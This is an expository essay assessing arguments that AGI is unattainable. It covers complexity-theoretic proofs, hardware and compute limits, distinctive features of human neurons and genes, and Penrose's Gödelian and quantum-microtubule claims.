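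According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is still intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that real-world engineers, who have messier data and higher ambitions, face a problem at least as hard. They expect any system built in the next few decades to be a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but is "wrong in exponentially many situations". They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a tractable way to make the pieces and join them would be a tractable way to make the whole.

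Van Rooij and Guest have since restated the result more starkly for psychologists. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, and they warn against using AI systems in place of human participants in experiments.

### Why a learner needs assumptions

Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe each situation, and a learner can only stay or leave. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different situations. A complete rule for behaviour has to pick staying or leaving for each one, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible rules. That number has 315,653 digits, and no learner could search through so many rules.

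Examples alone do not help much. If the learner has already seen the right behaviour in a million of the situations, then for each of the 48,576 that remain, exactly half of the rules that fit the examples give "stay" and half give "leave". Unless the learner assumes that some rules are more likely than others, the examples provide no information about the right behaviour in a new situation.

The same problem becomes easy if we assume that behaviour depends on just one of the 20 facts. There are then only 40 possible rules, because each fact could be a reason either to stay or to leave. Ten random examples will identify the right rule more than 95% of the time.

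The Ingenia theorem does not follow from counting alone, though, because the engineer may assume that a fairly short program does the job. If that program is at most 1,000 bits long, there are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates. By a standard result in learning theory, about 7,000 examples are enough to be 99% sure that any candidate that fits them all will be right at least 90% of the time. The engineer can easily collect that many examples. But trying 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs one by one is hopeless, and the theorem rules out any shortcut that works in every case.

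### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues start from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The input consists of examples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either an efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to determine which is true.

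The two cases can be hard to tell apart even though they are very different, because the examples can look just like coin tosses when a perfect program exists but nobody has found it.

The proof shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, set *K* = *k*, and run the method on the examples.
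3. Test the program that comes out on new examples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

This procedure gives the right answer almost every time. If a perfect program exists, each run has some chance of finding a program that beats a coin toss, so enough runs will almost certainly find one. For example, a method that works once in 100 runs will fail 500 times in a row less than 1% of the time. If no program of the permitted length beats a coin toss, the method cannot find one. Every step is fast, so the procedure would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. The fast method in step 1 therefore cannot exist.

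### Is the theorem about human behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects to step 2, which gives the method examples from an arbitrary mathematical puzzle, when it was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour but useless on the puzzle, and in that case the proof would fail.

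The proof does work if AI-by-Learning requires a method that succeeds on every distribution, and Guerzhoy points out that the appendix to the original paper defines it that way. But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are not learnable, and this doesn't establish whether human behaviour is one of them.

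Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Guerzhoy gives the examples of chess players, whose moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images, which have a layered structure that a learner can use. He also tests the argument by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The steps of the proof are no weaker after this change, so learning to recognise the images should also be intractable, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it in 2012.

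ImageNet is a fixed set of pictures, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow more complex. This difference may defend the theorem against the ImageNet example, but it also weakens the theorem as a forecast. People too deal with situations of limited complexity, and a result about growth without limit does not establish how much computation a situation of any particular size requires. Engineers who check computer chip designs regularly solve very large cases of an NP-hard problem, because those cases have structure that their programs can use.

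Van Rooij and colleagues also claim, it seems falsely, that existing AI systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible written replies of 20 characters made up of letters and spaces. Nearly all are gibberish, so a random string would almost never be something a person might say. Chatbots regularly produce replies that a person might give, so in ordinary written conversation they beat chance by an enormous margin. They may still differ from people in important ways, as van Rooij and colleagues emphasise.

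David Chapman made a similar argument from complexity theory at MIT in the 1980s. According to Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can’t Dance* (2016), he showed that no feasible, general method could let an AI plan for all contingencies. He concluded that human-level AI might be possible in principle but that the approaches then available were unlikely to achieve it. People have no method for planning for all contingencies either, so his result didn't show that a machine cannot plan as well as a person.

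### Could a better proof work?

Guerzhoy describes two main barriers to repairing the argument, though he does not claim that it is beyond repair. One is that nobody has a mathematical definition of "human-like", which a proof about human behaviour needs. *D* would have to be the actual distribution of what people do, described precisely enough to prove theorems about it.

The other barrier is that every learning system has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks, for instance, detect the same small features in every part of a picture, which makes them quick to train on photographs. The learner that assumed only one of 20 facts mattered had a very strong inductive bias. A proof that AGI is intractable would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour well enough. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a good one, but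 nobody has proved that they can't.

One could also look for human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People with pen and paper can carry out very complicated procedures, some of which produce results that no learner could predict from the inputs alone. Guerzhoy gives the example of encrypting messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once. A machine without the key can't learn to predict the encrypted text, but neither can another person, so this failure isn't evidence that the machine lacks human-level intelligence. A successful proof would need a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important to intelligence.

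Even a successful proof would cover only imitation, and a machine can do well without imitating people, as AlphaGo did at Go.

Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger argument against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that showing a search is bound to succeed requires a method that will find its target in a realistic amount of time, and that no company has shown it has one. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. AGI could still be possible even if it is not inevitable.

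### The objection that humans exist

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about how much computation it takes to find a human-like program. They allow that the program, once found, might run quickly, just as a combination lock takes seconds to open for someone who knows the combination and much longer for someone who has to try them all. This is their answer to the objection that human brains exist, so human-level intelligence cannot require an astronomical amount of computation.

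This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but brains also learn. Children learn to talk and behave much like the people around them from a limited sample of what those people do. They could not do this if the theorem applied to human behaviour and to every method of learning it. Presumably they can because they are born with brains suited to the world and the people they will meet, although the same brains would do badly on Hirahara's puzzles.

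Children got their inductive bias from evolution. Repeating evolution on computers might take far too much computation, but engineers do not have to find a suitable bias that way.

### Chips and the cost of progress

Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and is known for methods that let large AI models run on less hardware. He complains that people who expect AGI treat computation as an abstract idea, when it is a physical process that takes up space and uses energy. His argument does not use complexity theory.

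A chip has to bring data from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Smaller transistors mean that arithmetic now takes very few resources, but Dettmers says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. Larger memories are further away on average, so they are slower. Most of the area of a modern chip is now memory, and adding more arithmetic circuits would not help, because data could not reach them in time.

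Dettmers claims that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, stopped improving in performance for their price around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Chips used to store each number in an AI model in 16 bits, then in 8, and now sometimes in 4. Each halving lets a chip move about twice as many numbers in the same time, but two more halvings would reach a single bit. He expects improvements in connecting many chips together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

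This matters because Dettmers says of progress in general that "linear progress needs exponential resources". Suppose each equal step in an AI system's ability takes ten times as much computation as the one before. As long as chips become ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs the same. Once chips stop getting cheaper, a step that costs $1 billion is followed by steps that cost $10 billion and then $100 billion. In December 2025 Dettmers thought one or perhaps two years of such scaling were left.

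The argument depends on how much computation each step needs, which better methods can reduce. Dettmers himself notes that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai came close to the best models with far fewer resources. His *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a small open model improved on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, without a larger model or a better chip. The model kept misspelling the names of functions it tried to look up. Matching each misspelt name to the nearest real one raised its score from 0% to 7%, and making sure that its commands ended properly raised it to 14%. Further changes of this kind brought it to 24%, about level with GPT-4o at the time.

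Dettmers would say that such improvements also bring diminishing returns. He thinks the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, is already close to the best that physics allows. But he gives no proof, and it is hard to see how he could know this about designs nobody has tried.

His definition of AGI is also demanding because it includes physical work. He argues in part that data for training robots are too expensive to collect. That may be true, but it doesn't give us a reason to doubt that a machine could do the intellectual tasks that humans can. He also thinks AI agents should write more than 90% of code and text, so he is not sceptical about current AI.

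### How much capacity is left?

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, published a reply within a week. As Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises it, the largest training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic that their chips could theoretically perform, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu thinks that better software, designed together with the hardware, and training with 4-bit numbers could each recover much of the rest.

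He also calls current models a lagging indicator, because companies trained them on older chips. At the end of 2025, models did not yet show the effect of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

If training uses 20% of a chip's capacity, perfect software could make it at most five times faster. That is a large speedup, but companies can get it only once, and part of it is probably out of reach because chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data. In his debate with Fu on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers blamed the movement of data between memory and processor for holding back progress. Fu's point therefore shows only that the limit is further away than Dettmers suggests.

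Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, allow some of these claims to be checked a year later. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the group estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, hardware growth would match a fivefold gain from better software in less than two years.

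The slowdown partly fits Dettmers's view. Total computing power can also keep growing because companies buy more chips, which is the expensive growth he described. But Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimates how much work the world's AI chips could do running AI agents, and attributes the rapid rise largely to newer chips. That counts against his claim that chips no longer improve in any way that matters, though Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years of scaling has another year to run, so it is too early to call it wrong.

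Earlier forecasts also put the limits at various dates. *AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, estimated that the growth in computing for the largest training runs would become unsustainable in December 2025, or by December 2026 if the supply of chips was ten times larger than assumed. Companies are still adding capacity and releasing better models, but this does not disprove the forecast, since progress can continue after a particular rate of growth becomes unsustainable.

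Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* analysed 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all progress in performance. It forecast that the performance of GPUs built from present kinds of transistor would level off between 2027 and 2035, because transistors cannot shrink much below the size of an atom. This supports Dettmers's view that present chips will reach a limit, though it puts the limit later than he does. Nobody knows whether AGI needs more computation than such chips can provide.

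### Twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In an earlier online comment under the name tim_dettmers, Dettmers wrote that the brain packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any conventional computer people will ever design. He argued that silicon packed that tightly would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture it anyway.

However, an artificial mind could be much larger than a brain and use much more power. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2, whose computing equipment could draw an estimated 946 megawatts, enough to power 47 million human brains. Even if a human-level system needed a million times as much power as a brain, or 20 megawatts, Colossus 2 could run 47 such systems at once. But data has to travel further in a computer that fills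 a building, which is the problem Dettmers emphasises, so extra power doesn't make up for everything the brain gains by being compact.

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. It was less sure about 2028, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas.

Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a fetus with a larger brain. He thinks digital computers are approaching the same kind of limit. But the human limit he describes comes from digestion and pregnancy, which don't constrain data centres.

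*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the amount of computation in a human brain as a good upper bound on what AGI needs, since the brain achieves human-level intelligence with that much. This assumes that engineers know an algorithm at least as efficient as the brain's and can run it on their chips without too much waste. As with van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, the computation needed to run a mind is different from the computation needed to find it.

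A person also uses little energy to learn. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, which Colossus 2 at full power uses in 13 seconds. A machine might need far more energy than a child to learn the same things. But children show that a learner with the right starting point can reach human-level intelligence on very little energy, so finding that starting point may take more energy than the learning itself.

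## The argument from special features of the human brain

Children can learn so much from so little because they start with a human brain. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who builds devices that connect brains to machines, thinks engineers will never build an equivalent. "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it," he said, in remarks republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. He and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel wrote a short book that, according to the Nicolelis Lab, refutes the idea that any Turing machine could simulate a human brain.

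The argument is strongest when it is limited to human-level intelligence, because the intelligence of animals such as crows is then not a counterexample. Something about the human brain must account for the difference in intelligence between people and other animals. If it is a property of human brain tissue that artificial networks lack and engineers cannot copy, no amount of data or computation will produce AGI.

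A sceptic has to name a feature of the human brain, show that human-level intelligence needs it, and show that engineers can supply neither the feature nor a substitute. Neuroscientists can discover how the brain does something, but it is much harder to establish that this is the only way to do it, because measurements of a brain do not show what else would have worked. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, points out that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and that people can easily mistake features humans happen to have for features any general intelligence must have.

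### Nicolelis's reasons

Nicolelis told the journalist Kathleen Miles in 2015 that the brain arose through a long series of random events that will never happen again, and that nobody drew up a blueprint for it. He concluded that nobody can reverse engineer something they did not build.

But reverse engineering usually means working out how something works when you didn't build it. It doesn't require a blueprint or a repeat of the object's history. Nobody designed the human heart, yet people worked out that it is a pump, and surgeons can now implant mechanical pumps.

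Nicolelis also told Miles that the brain is "not amenable to a description by an algorithm". He pointed out that some mathematical functions are uncomputable, and compared the brain to the weather and the stock market, which nobody can predict exactly. But being unpredictable is different from being uncomputable. A chaotic computer program can be just as hard to predict, although every step it takes is computable. To show that no computer could do what a brain does, Nicolelis would need an example of a brain computing an uncomputable function, and he doesn't give one.

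He predicted that text composed by a computer would have "no subtleties, no metaphors, no second meanings", and therefore no irony. Chatbots now write metaphors and irony when asked.

Nicolelis's argument is mostly about brains in general. Other researchers have looked for features that distinguish human brains from those of other mammals, and a sceptic could make a stronger case from their measurements.

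### The number of neurons

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist, helped develop a simple way of counting neurons. Researchers dissolve brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, and count them in small samples. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons on average. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, about 16 billion of them, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, which in humans is almost all neocortex. The human share is ordinary, since most mammals have between 12% and 25% of their neurons there.

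The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, many more than the brains of other apes. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. But Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so they have relatively few neurons for their weight. In primates, neuron size hardly changes, and the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain weight. She calculated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

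Her group's 2014 paper, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, concludes that the human brain is "not extraordinary within primates", though it has more neurons than any other primate's. On this view, it is a scaled-up primate brain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* draws on her work to suggest that human abilities "might simply reflect the largest total number of neurons".

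The number of neurons in the cortex is a better candidate to explain human intelligence than the number in the whole brain. The whole-brain total cannot be the explanation, because elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement.

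The number of neurons in the human cortex varies a great deal between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies, with ranges of 10–25 billion, 14.7–32 billion and 7.2–14.4 billion neurons. In each study, the person with the most had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest. The people studied presumably all had ordinary human abilities, so intelligence doesn't require a precise number of neurons.

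A large number of cortical neurons may still be necessary for a brain to reach human-level intelligence. But if the human advantage comes from having more neurons of the usual primate kind, it is an advantage of quantity, and engineers can add units to an artificial network. Adding them takes money and energy, which is the problem Dettmers raised, but it doesn't require a special feature of the human brain.

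### Computation inside a single neuron

The comparison of numbers assumes that a neuron and an artificial unit do similar amounts of work. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that a neuron could be treated as a logic device that is either on or off. Artificial neural networks descend from this idea. A simple unit with two inputs, *x* and *y*, multiplies each by a weight and turns on if the sum exceeds a threshold *θ*:

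*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* > *θ*

Such a unit cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which means turning on when exactly one of the two inputs is on. When both inputs are off, their weighted sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *θ* is at least 0. The unit must turn on for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *θ*. *w*₁ + *w*₂ is therefore greater than 2*θ*, which is at least *θ*, so the unit also turns on when both inputs are on, when it should stay off. A network of three units can compute XOR. One detects "*x* or *y*", another detects "*x* and *y*", and the third turns on when the "or" unit is on and the "and" unit is off.

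Real neurons are more complicated, largely because of their dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of their input. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) studied slices of living cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. They placed one electrode on a neuron's cell body and another on a dendrite, and passed current into the dendrite.

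This set off electrical pulses in the dendrite itself. A drug that blocks sodium channels did not stop the pulses, but cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, did. The pulses were strongest when the current was just enough to trigger them and grew weaker as the current increased. An ordinary nerve pulse is almost the same size however strong the input is.

A response that is strongest for moderate input can produce XOR. Gidon and colleagues built a computer model of a neuron with two groups of 25 synapses on the same part of a dendrite. Either group alone triggered a strong pulse, but both together produced a weak one. They showed this only in the model. However, in four of the living cells they recorded, stronger current into the dendrite made the cell body fire less.

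Gidon and colleagues wrote that nobody had described such calcium pulses in the cortex of other mammals, but that doesn't show that only humans have them. Matthew Larkum, who led the research with Gidon, said almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, according to ECN Berlin. He thought the activity might be uniquely complex in humans, uniquely simple in rodents, or something in between.

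A neuron doesn't have to be human to compute XOR. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) describes a method for adjusting the strengths and positions of the synapses in a detailed model of a rat neuron. After training, the single model neuron could compute XOR, tell whether an odd or even number of ten inputs were on, and classify images and sounds with high accuracy.

It is also easy to give an artificial unit the response that Gidon and colleagues found. Suppose that its output is

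max(0, 1 − |*x* + *y* − 1|)

This unit outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on and 0 otherwise, so it computes XOR by itself. Engineers seldom need such units, because a few simpler ones do the same job.

### The cost of imitating a neuron

A few simple units can compute XOR, but imitating everything a cortical neuron does takes many more. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes a study that Beniaguev published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021. They fed random input to a detailed simulation of a neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex for more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained artificial networks to predict, from the same input, whether the simulated neuron would fire in each millisecond.

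A network with a single hidden unit was enough for a much simpler textbook model of a neuron, but the rat neuron required five to eight layers. The network that Beniaguev describes in most detail has seven layers of 128 units each and uses the previous 153 milliseconds of input.

Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels at synapses that let much current through only when the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of its neighbours. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the neuron.

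Beniaguev produced an artificial network that closely imitated a cortical neuron and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation. The neuron's complexity increased the computation needed to imitate it but did not make imitation impossible, so it does not show that artificial networks can never match a brain.

A much smaller model soon proved sufficient. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that Beniaguev's network was large because its design suited the task badly. They designed an artificial unit loosely based on a real neuron, with several slowly fading memories, and trained it on the same data. It reached the required accuracy with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million for Beniaguev's network. A version that grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed about 8,000.

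A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If all 16 billion neurons in a human cortex were as hard to imitate as the rat neuron, the earlier method would need

16 billion × 10 million = 1.6 × 10¹⁷ numbers

and the later one would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, which is 1,250 times fewer. This leaves out the rest of the brain and the changes in synapses that make learning possible. It also assumes that engineers know how to connect the imitation neurons, which they don't. But for neurons of a given complexity, the cost rises in proportion to their number. It does not grow exponentially, as the cost of an intractable problem does.

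Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared detailed models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*. They trained a three-layer network of fixed size to imitate each one, and treated a neuron as more complex if the network imitated it less accurately.

They measured the quality of an imitation by its AUC. This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the neuron fired than to one in which it did not. A perfect imitation has an AUC of 1. They converted this into a complexity index:

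FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. These values correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network's error was about twice as large for the human neurons. The trained networks are public, and in the results on Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the best network for each human neuron had an AUC between 0.993 and 0.996.

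These scores make the imitations look slightly better than they are. The neurons fired about once a second, so only about one millisecond in a thousand contained a pulse, and a network can miss some pulses and still have a high AUC. Even so, a fairly small network captured most of what each human neuron did.

The reported gap between humans and rats is also uncertain. Part of it came from larger dendrites, but much of it came from giving the human models synapses whose NMDA receptors depend more strongly on voltage. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave the model human neurons rat synapses, the gap shrank but did not disappear. *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* reports that other researchers have found NMDA receptors *less* able to set off pulses in human neurons of layers 2 and 3 than in rodent ones, probably because human dendrites are thicker. *Variation and convergence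 in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes further conflicting results and calls for more research.

The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. In its announcement on AlphaGalileo, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, the university claimed that human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals", but Aizenbud and colleagues compared them only with rat neurons. If monkey neurons are as complex as human ones, this complexity cannot explain why people are more intelligent than monkeys.

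The same announcement suggests that the findings may inspire a new generation of AI built from more powerful units, so the researchers who discovered this complexity do not treat it as impossible to copy. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) makes the moderate claim that human abilities "likely arise, in part, from the distinct properties of human neurons". It reports, for example, that human neurons can follow changes in their input at up to about 400–600 cycles a second, compared with 100–200 in rats. This speed may matter in a brain, but electronic circuits can follow changes millions of times faster.

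### Fewer ion channels

Neurons produce electrical signals by letting charged atoms through ion channels, which are pores in the cell's membrane. Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and colleagues compared neurons from layer 5 of the cortex in ten species of mammal. According to MIT, where they worked, the team measured two kinds of potassium channel and one that carries both potassium and sodium.

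In nine of the species, larger neurons had more channels per unit area of membrane, which offsets their lower ratio of surface to volume. A cylindrical fibre of diameter *d* and length *L* has a surface of π*dL* and a volume of π*d*²*L*/4, so its surface per unit of volume is 4/*d*. If the diameter doubles, each unit of volume has half as much membrane, so the membrane needs twice as many channels per unit of area to keep the number per unit of volume the same. That number was roughly constant across the nine species, although their brains differed enormously in size.

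Humans were the exception, with far fewer channels than the rule predicts. *One Disorder, Two Brains*, a review from November 2026, says that human cortex has about a quarter of the expected capacity to carry these currents per unit of volume. The comparison included marmosets and macaques, as the pictures in MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals* show, so the difference is not just between primates and rodents. But the researchers had not yet tested primates more closely related to humans, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals* (2021), so chimpanzees may have the same feature.

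Harnett's explanation is that fewer channels save energy, because a neuron has to pump back the charged atoms that pass through them. The human brain may use the saved energy for something else, but he had not yet found out what. *Beyond scaling*, a paper from July 2026, goes further and treats the human exception as the key to a different kind of brain architecture.

Even if that is right, it does little to support the sceptical argument. The unusual feature is a shortage of ion channels, and artificial networks have no ion channels. If the shortage benefits the brain by saving energy, a machine with a larger power supply can do without that saving.

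Several other peculiarities of human neurons seem to compensate for biological constraints. Human neurons are large, so signals fade along the dendrites. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* explains that their membranes store less charge than expected, which helps weak signals have an effect. *Adaptations of the axon initial segment in fast-spiking interneurons* (December 2025) found that one type of human neuron lacks certain potassium channels that are common in the same cells in mice. This lets the neuron fire at a lower voltage and makes up for its membrane's slow response. A computer has no large, slow membranes, so it doesn't need these solutions.

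### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Some genes that affect the growth of the cortex exist only in humans and their extinct relatives. The best known is *ARHGAP11B*, which arose as a partial copy of an older gene. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported in 2015 that it made the cells that produce neurons multiply in the brains of mouse embryos, and that some of these brains developed folds, which mouse brains normally lack. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmosets, which are small monkeys, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded neocortex.

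Another group of human genes, *NOTCH2NL*, keeps such cells multiplying for longer before they turn into neurons. The gene *SRGAP2C* slows the development of synapses and leaves neurons with more of them.

Not every difference between human and chimpanzee brains requires a new gene. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes small clumps of brain tissue that researchers grew from human and chimpanzee cells. One phase of cell division lasted 17.5 hours in the human cells and 12.8 hours in the chimpanzee cells. The paper suggests that small changes in gene regulation could prolong growth before birth and so produce a much larger brain.

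These experiments provide better evidence about causes than comparisons between species, because the researchers added a gene and observed what changed. But the genes affect intelligence by changing how many neurons and synapses a brain has and how they develop. An engineer who could build the resulting network another way wouldn't need the genes.

The genetic findings also suggest that evolution turned an ape's brain into a human one largely by adjusting how it grows. This counts against an intricate new component that appeared only in humans. AGI may still be hard to build, because engineers don't have an ape's brain to start from.

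### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Differences in neurons and genes can at most make a brain harder to imitate. The physicist Roger Penrose makes a more radical argument, that human understanding involves something no computer can do. He developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), building on a 1961 paper by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Like Penrose, Nicolelis appealed to the work of Kurt Gödel, telling Miles that Gödel had shown that mathematicians need intuition.

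Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a computer can apply. For any such system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* about numbers that is true exactly when *F* cannot prove *G*. If *F* did prove *G*, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that *G* is false, so *F* would contradict itself. A consistent *F*, meaning one that never contradicts itself, therefore cannot prove *G*, which makes *G* true.

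Penrose's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures everything a human mathematician can prove.
2. The mathematician can see that *F* is consistent.
3. The mathematician can therefore see that *G* is true.
4. *F* cannot prove *G*.
5. So *F* does not capture everything the mathematician can prove, which contradicts step 1.

The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made as early as 1960, is to step 2. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To do better than *F*, the mathematician must know that *F* is consistent. A system that captured everything a mathematician can do would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it contained a contradiction. Experts have missed contradictions in much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege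 spent years on a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1901.

Gödel did not think that his theorem settled whether a machine could match human mathematical intuition. He allowed that such a machine might exist, although people could never prove that it was equal to their intuition. Penrose found this implausible, because he thought natural selection was unlikely to have given our ancestors a hidden procedure for advanced mathematics. But natural selection could have given them a general, fallible ability to reason, which mathematicians later put to new uses.

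Whether something can prove a particular statement is also a poor test of its intelligence. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this doesn't mean everyone else is cleverer than Lucas. Similarly, a computer that uses a stronger system than *F* can prove the statement that *F* cannot prove.

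The theorem also applies only to consistent systems. A machine that makes mistakes and corrects them, as people do, doesn't have to be consistent in all its output. Alan Turing said in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

### Quantum effects in microtubules

If Penrose is right that no computation can produce human understanding, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. Known physics offers no clear example, so he proposed a new one. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two states at once, which physicists call a superposition. Penrose suggested that gravity makes every superposition collapse into a single state after a time of about

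*τ* ≈ *ħ*/*E*

where *ħ* is a constant of quantum physics and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two states. The outcome, he thought, would be neither random nor computable.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes of protein that help to give cells their shape and carry materials inside them. Penrose and Hameroff proposed that superpositions spread through the microtubules of many neurons and collapse together, often after about 25 milliseconds.

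A superposition is hard to sustain for 25 milliseconds in a warm, wet brain. When nearby particles interact with it, it leaks into its surroundings and stops having any useful effect, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would take about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing. For a superposition in a microtubule, he calculated about 10⁻¹³ seconds, roughly 250 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

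Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had not calculated the kind of superposition they had in mind. They calculated that theirs would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least 250 times too short. They argued that ordered water and gel around the microtubules might protect the superposition for long enough, but nobody has shown that this happens in a living brain.

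In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in how anaesthetics work. The result isn't evidence of lasting superpositions, let alone of a process that no computer can simulate. It also concerns consciousness rather than the ability to solve problems.

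Penrose's argument requires more than lasting superpositions. Ordinary quantum mechanics is computable, so a conventional computer can simulate a quantum system, although it may take far too long. The argument therefore also depends on his claim that the collapse of a superposition is uncomputable, which no experiment supports.

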